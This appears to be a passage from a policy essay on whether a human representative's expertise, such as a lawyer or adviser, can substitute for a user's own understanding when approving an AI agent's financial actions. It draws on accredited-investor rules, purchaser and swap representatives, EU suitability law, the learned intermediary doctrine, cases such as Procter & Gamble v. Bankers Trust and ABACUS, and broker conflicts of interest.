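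Someone judging the homeowner's lawyer could easily adapt these questions, asking whether the lawyer has handled this type of loan, gets information from anyone besides the AI agent, and has ever rejected one of the agent's proposals. A high approval rate is ambiguous, so a better check would be to plant some faulty proposals, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the representative catches.

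### The SEC considers an exam

In 2020 the SEC acknowledged that it had been using wealth as "a proxy for financial sophistication" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Sizing Up the SEC Accredited Investor Definition Changes*, 2020) and said wealth should not be the only way to qualify as an accredited investor. It began accepting three securities licences, for general securities representatives, private-offering representatives and investment advisers. Carman and colleagues found that about 1.7% of adults reported holding one, but this may be an overestimate because some people probably misunderstood the question.

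On 30 September 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on an exam that FINRA would develop and on five more credentials: the accounting licence, the chartered financial analyst and certified financial planner designations, and FINRA's investment-banking and research-analyst licences. The exam and credentials are at an earlier stage than a proposed rule, though people often describe them as part of one because the SEC proposed changes to investment-fund rules on the same day. *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status, fund rules refresh* (Almazora, 2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that financial thresholds "are not the sole indicators" of whether someone can assess an investment. A 2026 House bill would go further by letting some people qualify through their advisers.

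According to *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026), the exam would have roughly 75 multiple-choice questions, take two hours and cost about $100. Any adult could take it, and a pass would last for 10 years. It would be much fairer to a young accountant with student debt than a wealth test is. But someone who inherits $1.1 million would still become accredited overnight without learning anything, because the SEC isn't proposing to drop the wealth test.

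An exam still measures general knowledge, and markets can change a lot in 10 years. Hunter reports that registered funds' holdings of private credit grew from $170 billion to $270 billion between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. These loans rarely trade, so fund managers have to estimate what they are worth. A candidate could correctly answer a question about illiquid assets without knowing whether a particular fund has overvalued its loans. An exam or licence is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist representatives, but it can't replace questions about the deal itself.

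### Why exemptions exist at all

A protection can be expensive, and the people it protects may not want it. In *The Case for Micro-Offerings*, a Cato Institute briefing paper, Michel and Kruse (2026) argue that people should generally be free to make their own financial decisions. They say the wealth test shuts more than 87% of Americans out of private markets. Their best-known example is from 1980, when Massachusetts regulators barred residents from buying Apple's newly public shares because the regulators considered the shares too risky. But Apple was an exceptional success, and the example leaves out any bad investments the same regulators blocked.

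The Cato Institute's history of the exemption also argues that the rules are inconsistent. Anyone may put their life savings into a public company. General Motors shares traded above $40 in 2007 and below $1 in May 2009, and no rule stopped a schoolteacher from buying them as they fell. Yet the same teacher might not be allowed to put $500 into a friend's private company. That investment might even reduce the teacher's overall risk if it did well when their other assets did badly.

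Disclosure also costs money, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. Michel and Kruse cite SEC estimates that the form for one simplified type of public offering takes 748 hours to prepare and costs $74,800 in outside legal fees. A bakery trying to raise $100,000 can't afford that. In 2019, companies used the most popular private-offering exemption 24,636 times and raised $1.49 trillion. If they had all needed to register, some of that investment would have cost more and some would never have happened.

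*Regulating Investors Not Issuers* (Choi 2000) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that regulators should classify investors by how well informed they are and leave the well-informed ones free to bargain. Those investors would pay less for a security that lacked protections they valued, so sellers would have a reason to offer those protections. Regulators could then concentrate on the investors who need help. The proposal is closer to *Ralston Purina* than to the current wealth test, because it depends on what investors know about the companies they invest in.

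The same argument supports letting representatives consent for users. A homeowner's lawyer who can read a loan contract in ten minutes doesn't need the lender to explain every clause in plain language, and a lender that can deal with such lawyers may charge less. If the law didn't recognise the lawyer's understanding, the homeowner would pay for explanations they wouldn't read.

To avoid having to judge investors, Michel and Kruse also suggest letting anyone invest in very small offerings and capping what a company can raise at somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000 a year. But that limits investors' combined losses, and one person could still lose $50,000. For an AI agent, a limit on each user's spending would work better. If the worst outcome is a $30 mistake that the shop will refund, testing the representative's expertise first has little benefit.

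### Three disputes over buyers presumed expert

Nobody knows how often sophistication exemptions fail. Cooley PubCo notes that the SEC's staff have only limited information about who invests in private offerings and whether current practices protect them. The disputes below are well documented because they involved large losses and went to court. They can show how an exemption fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens among the tens of thousands of private offerings made each year. Large lawsuits also follow sudden market falls, so these cases overrepresent risks that a crash exposes. They leave out buyers who overpaid slightly for years without noticing and experts who spotted a bad deal and walked away.

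### Australian councils and their AAA ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many Australian local councils had spare cash to invest. Grange Securities, a broker that Lehman Brothers bought in 2007, sold some of them synthetic collateralised debt obligations. The buyer receives interest and, in return, takes on some of the losses if companies on a list fail to pay their debts.

The risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size on the list, and each default costs 0.6% of the total. A council buys the slice that absorbs losses between 4.8% and 6%. The council loses nothing in the first eight defaults, but its whole investment is gone after ten. The slice can have a high credit rating because eight defaults are unlikely, but it behaves very differently from a loan to a single safe company.

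Grange gave the councils documents about the products and emphasised their high ratings. It presented the products as safe for capital, easy to sell and suitable for cautious investors. State rules allowed councils to buy investments above a minimum rating, so to a finance officer the rating meant that a purchase was permitted as well as supposedly safe. But a credit rating is an opinion about the chance of default. It doesn't measure how much a council would get back if it had to sell early to repair a road.

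When the councils sued, Grange's side argued that they were capable of making their own investment decisions. Australian law readily presumes this of large buyers. A buyer who spends at least A$500,000 on a product can generally be classed as "wholesale" and lose some protections, and a council can reach that threshold with its residents' money. In *Wingecarribee Shire Council v Lehman Brothers Australia* (2012), the Federal Court found that the officers of the three lead councils lacked the expertise to assess these products and relied on Grange, and that Grange knew this. The court held Grange liable for negligence, misleading conduct and breach of its duty of loyalty. Some councils had also signed mandates that let Grange invest for them, and the court found that Grange had used this authority to buy unsuitable products. The three councils led a class action for about 70 councils, charities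 and other investors that reportedly lost around A$250 million. Lehman's Australian business was by then in liquidation, so they had to claim alongside its other creditors.

In this case, people mistook wealth for skill. When a large employer chooses an AI agent for its staff, a provider could make the same mistake by assuming that an organisation with a big budget must have somebody who understands the terms. A designer should ask for the name of the person who will review the action and find out what that person has reviewed before.

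The second case, *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), is more worrying because experts were involved at every stage. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO created notes called constant proportion debt obligations, which used borrowed money to bet that large companies would keep paying their debts, and increased the bet after losses to win the money back. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the notes AAA, the highest rating. Local Government Financial Services, a firm that specialised in investing for councils, bought the notes and sold some of them to a group of councils in New South Wales. The councils invested roughly A$16 million and lost more than 90% of it when the notes collapsed in 2008.

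The councils knew the rating and the promised interest rate but had no practical way to check the mathematical model behind the rating. The specialist firm relied on the rating too. An important input to the model was an estimate of how much the market would fluctuate. S&P had accepted ABN AMRO's estimate without calculating its own, and the real figure was much higher. The court found that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA. It held S&P, ABN AMRO and the specialist firm liable, and an appeal court upheld the main findings in 2014.

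S&P pointed to disclaimers warning investors not to rely on its rating as investment advice. The courts rejected this argument because S&P knew that investors would rely on the rating and could not second-guess it. The rating was in effect a representative's opinion on a deal that the councils couldn't review themselves.

Several expert approvals can therefore rest on one unchecked number. Suppose an AI agent tells the homeowner's lawyer that a loan will save $34,000, the lawyer passes this on to a financial planner, and both approve the loan. The homeowner has two professional approvals, but nobody has checked the saving. At least one reviewer should recalculate the figure from the lender's contract, without using the agent's summary.

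### Procter & Gamble and a swap it didn't understand

Procter & Gamble was a much more plausible expert. The consumer-goods company had a professional treasury department that managed billions of dollars in debt and had used derivatives before. In November 1993 it agreed to a five-year interest-rate swap with the bank Bankers Trust, with each side's payments calculated on a notional amount of $200 million. The swap initially let it pay 0.75 percentage points less than a standard short-term borrowing rate, a saving of about $1.5 million a year.

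In return, Procter & Gamble agreed to pay an additional spread if interest rates rose. The spread was zero for the first six months, after which a formula would set it for the remaining four and a half years:

additional spread = the larger of zero and (98.5 × five-year Treasury yield ÷ 5.78% − price of a 30-year Treasury bond) ÷ 100

When interest rates rise, yields go up and bond prices go down, and both changes hurt the company under the formula. These combinations of yield and price are illustrative.

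| Five-year yield | 30-year bond price | Additional spread | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5% | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.0% | 95 | 7.2 percentage points | $14.5 million |
| 6.5% | 90 | 20.8 percentage points | $41.5 million |

A rise of half a point costs nothing, but the next half-point costs nearly ten times the annual saving. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in early 1994. That April, Procter & Gamble announced a pre-tax charge of $157 million on this swap and a second one linked to German interest rates.

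Procter & Gamble knew the swap's formula, which was in the contract. It complained that Bankers Trust had not explained how sensitive the swap was to interest rates, and had not disclosed the model it used to calculate what Procter & Gamble would have to pay to get out. In *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Bankers Trust Co.* (1996), a federal district court dismissed many of the company's claims. It held that the bank had no fiduciary duty to Procter & Gamble because the two were commercial counterparties, and the bank didn't become an adviser just by knowing more about the product. However, the court said that New York law could require a party with superior knowledge to disclose important information that the other side couldn't readily obtain. The companies settled before a trial on the remaining claims, with Procter & Gamble paying $35 million and Bankers Trust giving up most of what it said it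 was owed.

Both companies could find support in this result. Procter & Gamble had the staff and money to calculate what would happen if rates rose, or to hire somebody who could. A rule that always protected such a buyer would encourage it to take risks and sue when it lost money. But Procter & Gamble's general ability to manage debt was poor evidence that its staff understood this formula, a distinction made in FINRA's 1996 guidance.

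A simple way to test a representative is to change a condition and ask what happens. Suppose a lender offers the homeowner $240,000 over 20 years at 5%, with the rate resetting after two years. The first payments would be about $1,584 a month, well below the $1,719 on the fixed loan at 6%. A representative who understands the offer should be able to work out that the payment would rise to about $2,110 if the rate reset to 9%, and should know what it would cost to leave the loan then. Someone who can only repeat the opening rate isn't ready to accept the offer, even after 20 years of handling ordinary mortgages.

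The same test works for actions that don't involve borrowing. If an AI agent proposes to share bank records with a new service, the test could be whether the representative can explain what happens to the copies if the homeowner cancels next week. If they can't, the agent should wait until somebody finds out.

### ABACUS and the missing fact

In the last case, a specialist analysed the right product but lacked an important fact. In 2007 the hedge fund Paulson & Co. wanted to bet that US mortgage securities would fall in value. It paid Goldman Sachs about $15 million to structure and market ABACUS 2007-AC1, a synthetic collateralised debt obligation tied to a list of securities backed by home loans. Other investors would take the opposite side of the bet.

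ACA Management, a firm with experience in selecting such securities, acted as the portfolio selection agent. IKB, a German bank, invested $150 million. According to the SEC's complaint, IKB had told Goldman that it was no longer comfortable buying these products unless an independent specialist managed the selection. IKB had experience of its own but also wanted ACA's judgement.

The marketing documents told investors that ACA had selected the portfolio but left out that Paulson had helped choose it and would profit if it failed, according to the SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010). The SEC also alleged that Fabrice Tourre, the Goldman employee mainly responsible for the deal, had misled ACA into believing that Paulson was investing about $200 million on the same side as the other investors. ACA therefore had a reason to treat Paulson's suggestions as those of a partner.

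The deal closed on 26 April 2007. According to FindLaw's summary of the complaint, *SEC Sues Goldman Sachs, VP, for Mortgage-Backed Securities Fraud*, rating agencies had downgraded 83% of the portfolio's securities by 24 October. Claims Journal's *SEC Charges Goldman Sachs with Civil Fraud* (2010) reports that the figure reached 99% within just over nine months of closing, and that the SEC put investors' losses at over $1 billion. IKB lost almost its entire investment.

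Goldman had a serious defence, which the blog Slowscaler (2010) reproduced. ACA had evaluated every security with its own models and rejected more than half of Paulson's initial suggestions. It was also the largest investor, with $951 million at risk, so it had a strong reason to be careful. Goldman said that the investors were professionals with extensive experience in this market, and that Goldman itself had lost more than $90 million on the deal. On this view, the quality of the securities did not depend on who had suggested them, and experts had examined them all.

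People use other people's motives as evidence, which is a problem for this defence. An analyst who learns that the person suggesting a security expects it to fail will look harder at it, and may ask what that person has noticed. ACA could not learn which side of the deal Paulson was on by studying the mortgages, however carefully. The same problem weakens Choi's argument for leaving informed investors to bargain, because an investor can't demand a lower price for a conflict of interest that nobody has revealed.

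Goldman settled in July 2010 for $550 million without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. But it acknowledged that its marketing materials were incomplete, and that it was a mistake to describe the portfolio as "selected by" ACA without disclosing Paulson's role and opposing interests. Fortune (2010) reports that $150 million of the settlement went to IKB. It also quotes the SEC's enforcement chief, Robert Khuzami, who said that "no investor" was "too sophisticated" for a firm to escape a heavy penalty for treating them dishonestly. In 2013 a jury found Tourre liable for fraud.

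Whether ACA could have discovered the truth is less certain. Its affiliate ACA Financial Guaranty sued Goldman for fraud in January 2011, seeking $30 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages, according to National Mortgage Professional's *ACA Financial Guaranty Sues Goldman Sachs for Fraud Over Bad CDOs* (2011). A New York appeals court dismissed the claim in 2013, reasoning that a sophisticated company could have asked Paulson about its position. The state's highest court revived the case in 2015 because it needed more evidence to decide whether ACA was justified in relying on what Goldman told it. So courts may expect an expert to ask more questions than an ordinary buyer, and a representative's expertise could make it harder for the user to recover a loss.

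The ABACUS problem could easily arise with an AI agent. The homeowner's lawyer might receive three loan offers and choose the best one without knowing that the agent's provider had removed two cheaper lenders from the list. More skill in reading loan contracts wouldn't reveal the omission. The lawyer needs to ask the provider, in writing, who chose the shortlist, what was left out and who profits from each option. The provider should remain liable for false answers, however skilled the lawyer is.

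## Appointing an adviser whose expertise counts as the client's

Imputed knowledge covers only the facts that a lawyer knows, so hiring one who understands mortgages doesn't make a homeowner an expert buyer. A few rules also treat the client as having the adviser's skill, which lets the counterparty drop a protection it would otherwise owe. These rules usually set conditions on the appointment. They cover private share sales and swaps in the United States and investment advice in the European Union. US courts apply a similar idea to prescription drugs.

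### One representative for one investment

Suppose a schoolteacher wants to invest $10,000 in a private brewery but isn't an accredited investor and can't value a company. Rule 506(b), the SEC's main private-offering rule, lets the brewery sell to the teacher if the teacher can evaluate the investment with the help of a purchaser representative. According to SEC staff guidance (2025), the representative supplies the business sophistication the buyer lacks. The staff won't say whether a representative can do this outside Rule 506(b), so a brewery that misses one of the rule's conditions can't be confident that the sale is still legal.

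The eCFR's *Regulation D*, the US government's online text of the private-offering rules, sets four conditions. First, the representative must know enough about finance and business to evaluate the investment, either alone or together with the buyer. If the teacher used to manage a pub and the representative is an accountant, they might meet this condition together when neither would alone.

Second, the representative can't be a director, officer, employee or affiliate of the company selling the shares, or own 10% or more of any class of its shares. The buyer's relatives are exempt if they are first cousins or closer. If the brewery's finance director is the teacher's brother, he can represent the teacher in buying the brewery's shares. The exception makes sense if relatives look after each other, but they also talk each other into bad investments.

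Third, the teacher must acknowledge the representative in writing during the transaction. Fourth, the representative must tell the teacher in writing, a reasonable time before the sale, about any material relationship with the brewery and any payment resulting from it. This covers current and planned relationships and any from the past two years.

The acknowledgement and the disclosure must both refer to the specific investment. Under a note to the rule, a blanket acknowledgement in advance, for example for all private offerings, is not enough. A form the teacher signed in January couldn't have disclosed that the accountant would start working for the brewery in June. FINRA's rule for institutions is looser because it allows one declaration to cover all future transactions.

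The representative makes up for the teacher's lack of expertise, but the brewery must still provide detailed disclosures, and the laws against fraud still apply. The teacher also still counts towards the limit of 35 non-accredited buyers. An adviser with 200 such clients can't count them as one buyer, even if the adviser makes all their investment decisions.

However, the brewery only needs to reasonably believe that the representative meets the conditions. If the accountant invented a qualification and the brewery had no reason to doubt it, the brewery can keep its exemption, and the teacher may have to sue the accountant.

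### Can the seller's own lawyer represent the buyer?

The SEC's staff say that a lawyer from the firm that represents the issuer (the company selling the shares) can serve as a purchaser representative if the lawyer discloses the relationship and isn't an affiliate, director, officer, employee or 10% shareholder of the issuer. This answer dates from January 2009 and was still on the staff's page of current answers after an update in January 2026. The same answer appears in almost the same words in the SEC's *Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations*, an older collection of staff views.

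The staff also allow the issuer to pay the representative's fees if the payment is disclosed. But they generally don't allow an officer of the company that manages an investment partnership to represent someone buying into that partnership. So an outsider who depends on the seller for income can serve as a representative, but someone who holds a position with the seller generally can't.

One reason to allow this is that the lawyer who drafted the brewery's documents knows them better than anyone the teacher could afford to hire. A second law firm might also cost more than a $10,000 investment could justify. Under another note to the rule, disclosure doesn't end the representative's obligation to act in the buyer's interest, so a lawyer who kept quiet about a bad term couldn't use the disclosure as an excuse.

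But the teacher needs a representative because they can't judge the investment, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether the lawyer's advice is biased. The lawyer may know something damaging, such as the loss of the brewery's largest customer, and owe the brewery a duty to keep it secret. Lawyers' conduct rules may forbid the appointment even though the securities rule permits it. If an AI agent's provider offered the homeowner a lawyer from the provider's own law firm, the homeowner would do better to find another lawyer, even if the provider fully disclosed the connection.

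### Swaps for cities and pension plans

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, sets stricter conditions for representatives of public bodies, pension plans and endowments. The current conditions are in its *Revisions to Business Conduct and Swap Documentation Requirements for Swap Dealers* (2025), which took effect on 29 January 2026. Before entering into a swap with a city, a dealer must have a reasonable basis to believe that the city has a qualified independent representative.

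The representative must know enough to evaluate the transaction and its risks. It must also assess whether the price is fair and the swap is appropriate, following any guidelines the city has given it. Suppose the city has a $50 million variable-rate loan, and a dealer offers a swap that fixes the rate at 4.1% for ten years when the midpoint of market prices is 4.0%. The difference costs the city $50,000 a year, or $500,000 over ten years if the balance doesn't change. The representative has to decide whether that charge is reasonable and whether the city should fix its rate at all.

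This has become harder because the CFTC has dropped two disclosure requirements for swap dealers. *Business Conduct Standards for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the earlier rules. Dealers generally had to disclose the midpoint price before a trade. For many swaps, they also had to tell customers that they could request an analysis of how the swap would perform in different scenarios, including severe ones. Trade associations had argued that the midpoint price gave customers little information and could delay trades. A city's representative may now have to produce the price and the analysis itself, so its expertise matters more.

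The representative must accept a duty to act in the city's best interests and make appropriate and timely disclosures to it. It must also be free of any "statutory disqualification", meaning grounds on which the CFTC could refuse or restrict someone's registration. Since the 2025 revision, representatives registered with the CFTC fail this condition only if the CFTC has actually refused, revoked or restricted their registration. The agency explained that a minor compliance violation could previously have disqualified a registered adviser even when the agency had chosen not to act.

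Representatives of states, cities and government pension plans must also be subject to limits on political donations, unless they are the client's own employees. Otherwise an adviser could win the job by donating to the official who makes the appointment.

Finally, the representative must be independent of the dealer, and there is a detailed test for this:

- The representative has not worked for the dealer as an "associated person", such as a salesperson, within the past year.
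- Neither is a principal of the other, for example as a director or major owner.
- Neither controls the other, and nobody else controls both.
- The dealer did not refer, recommend or introduce the representative to the client within the past year.
- The representative discloses its material conflicts of interest to the client and follows policies to manage them.

The ban on introductions deals with a representative who has never worked for the dealer but hopes the dealer will send more clients. The rule for private share sales has no such ban, so the brewery could recommend its own lawyer to the teacher.

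The representative of a private-sector pension plan governed by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the main US law on such plans, only has to be a fiduciary as that law defines the term.

### When the dealer can rely on a signature

A dealer doesn't have to investigate the city's representative. The dealer is presumed to have a reasonable basis for its belief if it receives two written statements. In one, the city states that it followed written policies in good faith to choose a qualified representative and monitor its performance. In the other, the representative states that it has policies for meeting the conditions, passes the independence test and is legally bound to comply. For an ERISA plan, the dealer needs only the representative's name and contact details and a statement that the representative is a fiduciary.

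The dealer can rely on the same statements for later swaps if the client agrees to report material changes. But it can't rely on a statement if it has information that would make a reasonable person question the statement. For example, a signed statement of independence won't protect a dealer whose emails show that it introduced the representative to the city six months ago.

If dealers had to check representatives' qualifications for themselves, they could reject a tough negotiator as "unqualified". To guard against this, the rule requires a dealer that initially finds a representative inadequate to write down why and send the decision to its chief compliance officer, who checks that it has a substantial and unbiased basis.

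Almost every client signs the statements, so a dealer can't use them to tell a good representative from a poor one. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, put the statements into a standard protocol in 2012, and more than 32,000 entities have joined it. The CFTC believes that all or nearly all of the public bodies, plans and endowments that trade with dealers have made the statements. They still give the client something to enforce if the representative turns out to be unqualified.

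The client also gives up a protection by signing. A dealer that recommends a swap tailored to a city normally has to reasonably determine that the swap is in the city's best interests. It can avoid this duty if it expresses no opinion on whether the city should go ahead and discloses that it isn't acting in the city's best interests. The city must also state that it will rely on its own representative, not the dealer. A city that appoints a poor representative could therefore get bad advice and also lose the protection of the dealer's duty.

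The 2025 revision also widened an exception for standardised swaps. Dealers already didn't have to check for a representative when they traded on an exchange or similar platform without knowing who the customer was. Now they also don't have to check when they know the customer is a city, provided the swap trades on such a platform and both sides intend to clear it. In clearing, a clearing house steps in between the two sides, so the city has no continuing relationship with the dealer.

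The CFTC reasoned that prices and risk information for these swaps are available elsewhere. It also pointed out that nearly all customers had already signed statements that they wouldn't rely on the dealer's recommendations or would have them independently evaluated. The first argument is much stronger, since the customers' statements are the same standard ones that almost everyone signs. But a city can't tell from a public price whether it needs a swap. A city with a $50 million loan could buy a $100 million swap at a fair price and end up betting on interest rates with the other $50 million.

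### Europe separates knowledge from objectives

EU law requires an investment firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio to assess whether an investment is suitable for the client. The firm must consider whether the client understands the risks, can afford the possible losses, and has objectives that the investment fits, including the level of risk they want to take. Under Article 54(6) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, if someone else represents the client, the firm assesses the representative's knowledge and experience but the client's own finances and objectives.

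Suppose an 82-year-old woman has €100,000 in savings and expects to need most of it for a care home within two years. Her daughter, a fund manager, has a power of attorney. A bank considers recommending a private equity fund that would lock up the money for ten years. The fund meets the knowledge requirement because the daughter understands such funds well, but it fails on objectives and finances because her mother needs the money soon. The bank might approve the fund if it assessed only the daughter, but if it assessed only the mother, it might have to reject even a sensible bond because she had never bought one.

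The same division would suit the homeowner choosing between a 20-year and a 30-year mortgage. The lawyer would judge the terms, and the homeowner would set the objectives.

Even under this rule, the bank may learn about the mother's objectives only from her daughter. The daughter might honestly assume that her mother wants to leave an inheritance when her mother would prefer a nicer care home. If the mother is able to answer, a careful firm would ask her directly. With an AI agent, the user could state their objectives before the representative sees any offers, and the representative could work from that statement instead of the agent's summary.

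Couples and other groups are harder to assess. The firm must have a recorded policy on whose information it will collect. If the members can't agree, guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority recommend that the firm go by the member with the least knowledge, the weakest finances or the most conservative objectives. An AI agent that refinances a couple's joint mortgage could face a similar disagreement if one partner wants to retire early and the other wants to keep the monthly payment low.

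Article 54(6) sets much looser requirements for the representative than the US rules do. It doesn't require independence from the investment firm or a new acknowledgement for each investment, so other laws have to cover any conflict of interest the representative has. It also refers to one natural person representing another, which doesn't obviously include software.

### When a drug company can warn the doctor instead

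Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, a company that makes a prescription drug can generally meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, without warning the patient directly. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), and most states now follow the doctrine.

Courts give several reasons for letting a drug company warn the doctor instead of the patient. Patients can't legally get the drug without a doctor, so a warning to the doctor arrives before the decision. The doctor, unlike the company, knows the patient's medical history and can work out which of dozens of possible side effects matter for this person. A long technical warning might also frighten a patient away from a drug they need. The company often has no practical way to reach each patient, although that argument is weaker now than it was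 in 1966.

The doctor receives the manufacturer's warning but doesn't consent for a competent patient. The doctor has a separate duty to explain the important risks, and the patient then decides. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that fails to warn the doctor properly can be liable even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment after a stronger warning. The patient can win by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused.

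Courts have made exceptions where the doctor isn't really acting as an intermediary. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from an oral vaccine he took at a mass clinic in Montana, where no doctor had considered his individual case. The vaccine's risk of causing polio was about one in a million, and his risk of catching it without the vaccine was about as small. The court held that the company should have made sure people were warned, because somebody in his position had a real choice. In 1986 Congress largely removed this liability for vaccines covered by a federal compensation programme, and required health providers to hand out written information.

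The other exception is for advertising. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court considered Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had advertised directly to women. The court held that a company that markets a drug to patients can't rely on the doctor alone to warn them, though it presumed that a warning approved by the Food and Drug Administration was adequate. Other states have been reluctant to follow. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make an exception for a patient who watched Centocor's video in a clinic after her doctor had prescribed the drug.

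The Texas approach makes sense if doctors still assess patients independently of any advertising the patients have seen. New Jersey's makes more sense if advertising leads patients to ask for a drug by name and doctors have little time to argue. The same question would arise if a provider advertised its AI agent to homeowners as an easy way to save money, then disclosed the referral fees only to their lawyers. The lawyers might explain the fees, but the provider's advertising would have created the expectation that needed correcting.

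### The House bill would accredit people who get advice

A bill in the US Congress would make it much easier to qualify as an accredited investor through an adviser. Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former state securities regulator, introduced the Informed Investor Access Act just before the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Under the bill, a person who receives personalised advice or a recommendation from a registered investment adviser or broker would count as an accredited investor for that transaction (Almazora, 2026, *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*).

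The law already lets some clients qualify through an expert, but usually the expert has to make the decision. A trust with more than $5 million in assets qualifies if a sophisticated person directs the purchase, and a wealthy family's members can qualify when the firm managing their money directs the investment. According to SEC staff, a pension plan with less than $5 million doesn't qualify under the pension-plan category if a registered adviser only advises its trustee, but does if the adviser has full discretion over investments. The bill would let an individual qualify on advice alone.

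This would let clients keep the final decision, which many of them want. Downing argues that people shouldn't need wealth to access investments that build it. Supporters, including several trade groups for advisers and brokers, point out that the law already regulates the advice. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, brokers must meet a separate best-interest standard, and both must consider the client's finances, objectives and tolerance for risk.

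But the teacher could lose more protection than with a purchaser representative. As an accredited investor, the teacher would no longer be entitled to the brewery's detailed disclosures or count towards the limit of 35. If clients qualified even when their adviser recommended against the deal, the teacher could ignore the advice and still lose protection because of the adviser's expertise. A safer version would require the adviser to support the investment in writing and disclose any ties to the seller.

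Shaw (2026), in *SEC rule would let investors take exam to qualify as accredited*, also describes the SEC's own plans for an exam and more credentials. Under these plans, a financial planner could qualify through their own training, but their clients could not qualify through the planner. Cohen (2026), in *SEC alts proposals may spark compliance 'culture shock' for managers*, quotes a compliance consultant, Shane McGreevy, who stresses that investors themselves need to understand what they are buying, including that they may be unable to sell when they want to. An adviser can explain this risk to the teacher, but the teacher will bear it if they need the money and cannot sell.

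### Comparing the conditions

| | Purchaser representative | Swap representative for a city | European rule | Learned intermediary | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose knowledge counts** | Representative's, alone or combined with the buyer's | Representative's | Representative's | Doctor's | Registered adviser's or broker's |
| **Ties to the seller** | No insiders or 10% owners, except relatives of the buyer. Other ties disclosed. | No recent job, control or introduction. Conflicts disclosed and managed. | No test in this rule | No test in this doctrine | Existing rules for advisers and brokers |
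| **Duty to the client** | Act in the buyer's interest | Act in the city's best interests, with a legal obligation to meet the conditions | Depends on other law | Professional duty of care | Fiduciary duty or best-interest standard |
| **Appointment** | Written, for each investment | Written statements that can cover later swaps | Authority to represent the client | Doctor treats the individual patient | Personalised advice on the transaction |
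| **Client's remaining role** | Receives the seller's disclosures and decides | Can set guidelines and must monitor the representative | Supplies finances and objectives | Hears the risks from the doctor and consents | Decides, without a right to the seller's detailed disclosures |

Most of these conditions would work for AI agents' actions. The representative should understand the particular action, disclose its ties to the provider and the counterparty, and owe the user an enforceable duty, and the provider shouldn't choose the representative. The user should set the objectives and still be told about any risk or conflict of interest that they could refuse. Written acknowledgement of each deal suits a mortgage, but for an agent that takes hundreds of small actions a day, it would bring back the reflexive approvals that make people want a representative. The user could instead appoint the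 representative for a narrow class of actions, with a spending cap and an expiry date, and renew the appointment if the representative's ties change. Providers should also have less freedom than swap dealers to rely on written statements, because providers can often see how the representative behaves. If a provider can see in its logs that a lawyer approves 40-page contracts in ten seconds, it has good reason to doubt the lawyer's signed statement that they evaluate each one.

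## Checking who pays the representative

A representative with valid authority and real expertise can still give bad advice if somebody pays them more for it. The rules for private share sales mostly require the representative to disclose ties to the seller, while the rules for city swaps ban some ties. To choose between these approaches, a designer needs to know how much conflicts of interest distort advice and whether disclosing them helps.

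### Four conflicts to look for

Suppose the homeowner hires a mortgage broker to choose among the offers the AI agent has collected. The broker's pay could conflict with the homeowner's interests.

| Conflict | How it could affect the refinancing | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | A broker who earns 1% of the loan gets $2,400 on $240,000, and $2,900 if the homeowner borrows an extra $50,000 in cash. | The fee agreement. Ask how the fee changes with a larger loan. |
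| Payment by the counterparty | Lender A pays brokers 2% and lender B pays 1.5%, so the broker earns $1,200 more by choosing A. | The broker's agreements with the lenders. Ask what each one would have paid. |
| Hope of repeat business | Lender A sends the broker 50 customers a year, and the broker doesn't want to lose them. | A list of the broker's main sources of clients and income. Ask how often the broker has advised against lender A. |
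| Fee only if the deal closes | The broker earns nothing by telling the homeowner to keep the old loan. | The payment terms in the engagement letter. Ask what the broker earns if the homeowner walks away. |

A borrower can easily learn too late what a lender pays the broker. In the United States, the Loan Estimate that a borrower receives soon after applying doesn't show this payment. The Closing Disclosure does, but it can arrive as late as three business days before closing, when few people want to start again.

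Some payments are harder to trace. *Private Pensions* (2009), testimony to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office, describes consultants who persuaded pension plans to send their trades through a connected brokerage. Part of the trading commission then went towards the consultant's fee. The plan might get a worse price on its trades, and it didn't always know when it had paid the fee in full, because it paid through commissions. Someone checking this arrangement would need the plan's trading statements as well as the consultant's contract. US pension plans also report payments to service providers on Schedule C of an annual government form, but they can report only the payments they know about.

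Hope of repeat business is even harder to document, because it doesn't show up in any single payment. A lawyer who repeatedly gets clients from one company has a reason to keep that company happy. One lawyer got clients this way from Access Funding, a Maryland buyer of injury settlements.

The most important question for the homeowner to ask is how much the broker and the broker's firm would earn from each offer, and from advising against all of them. The broker should answer in writing and in dollars, because a homeowner who reads only "We may receive compensation from lenders" can't tell which lender to be suspicious of.

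### How much conflicts cost clients

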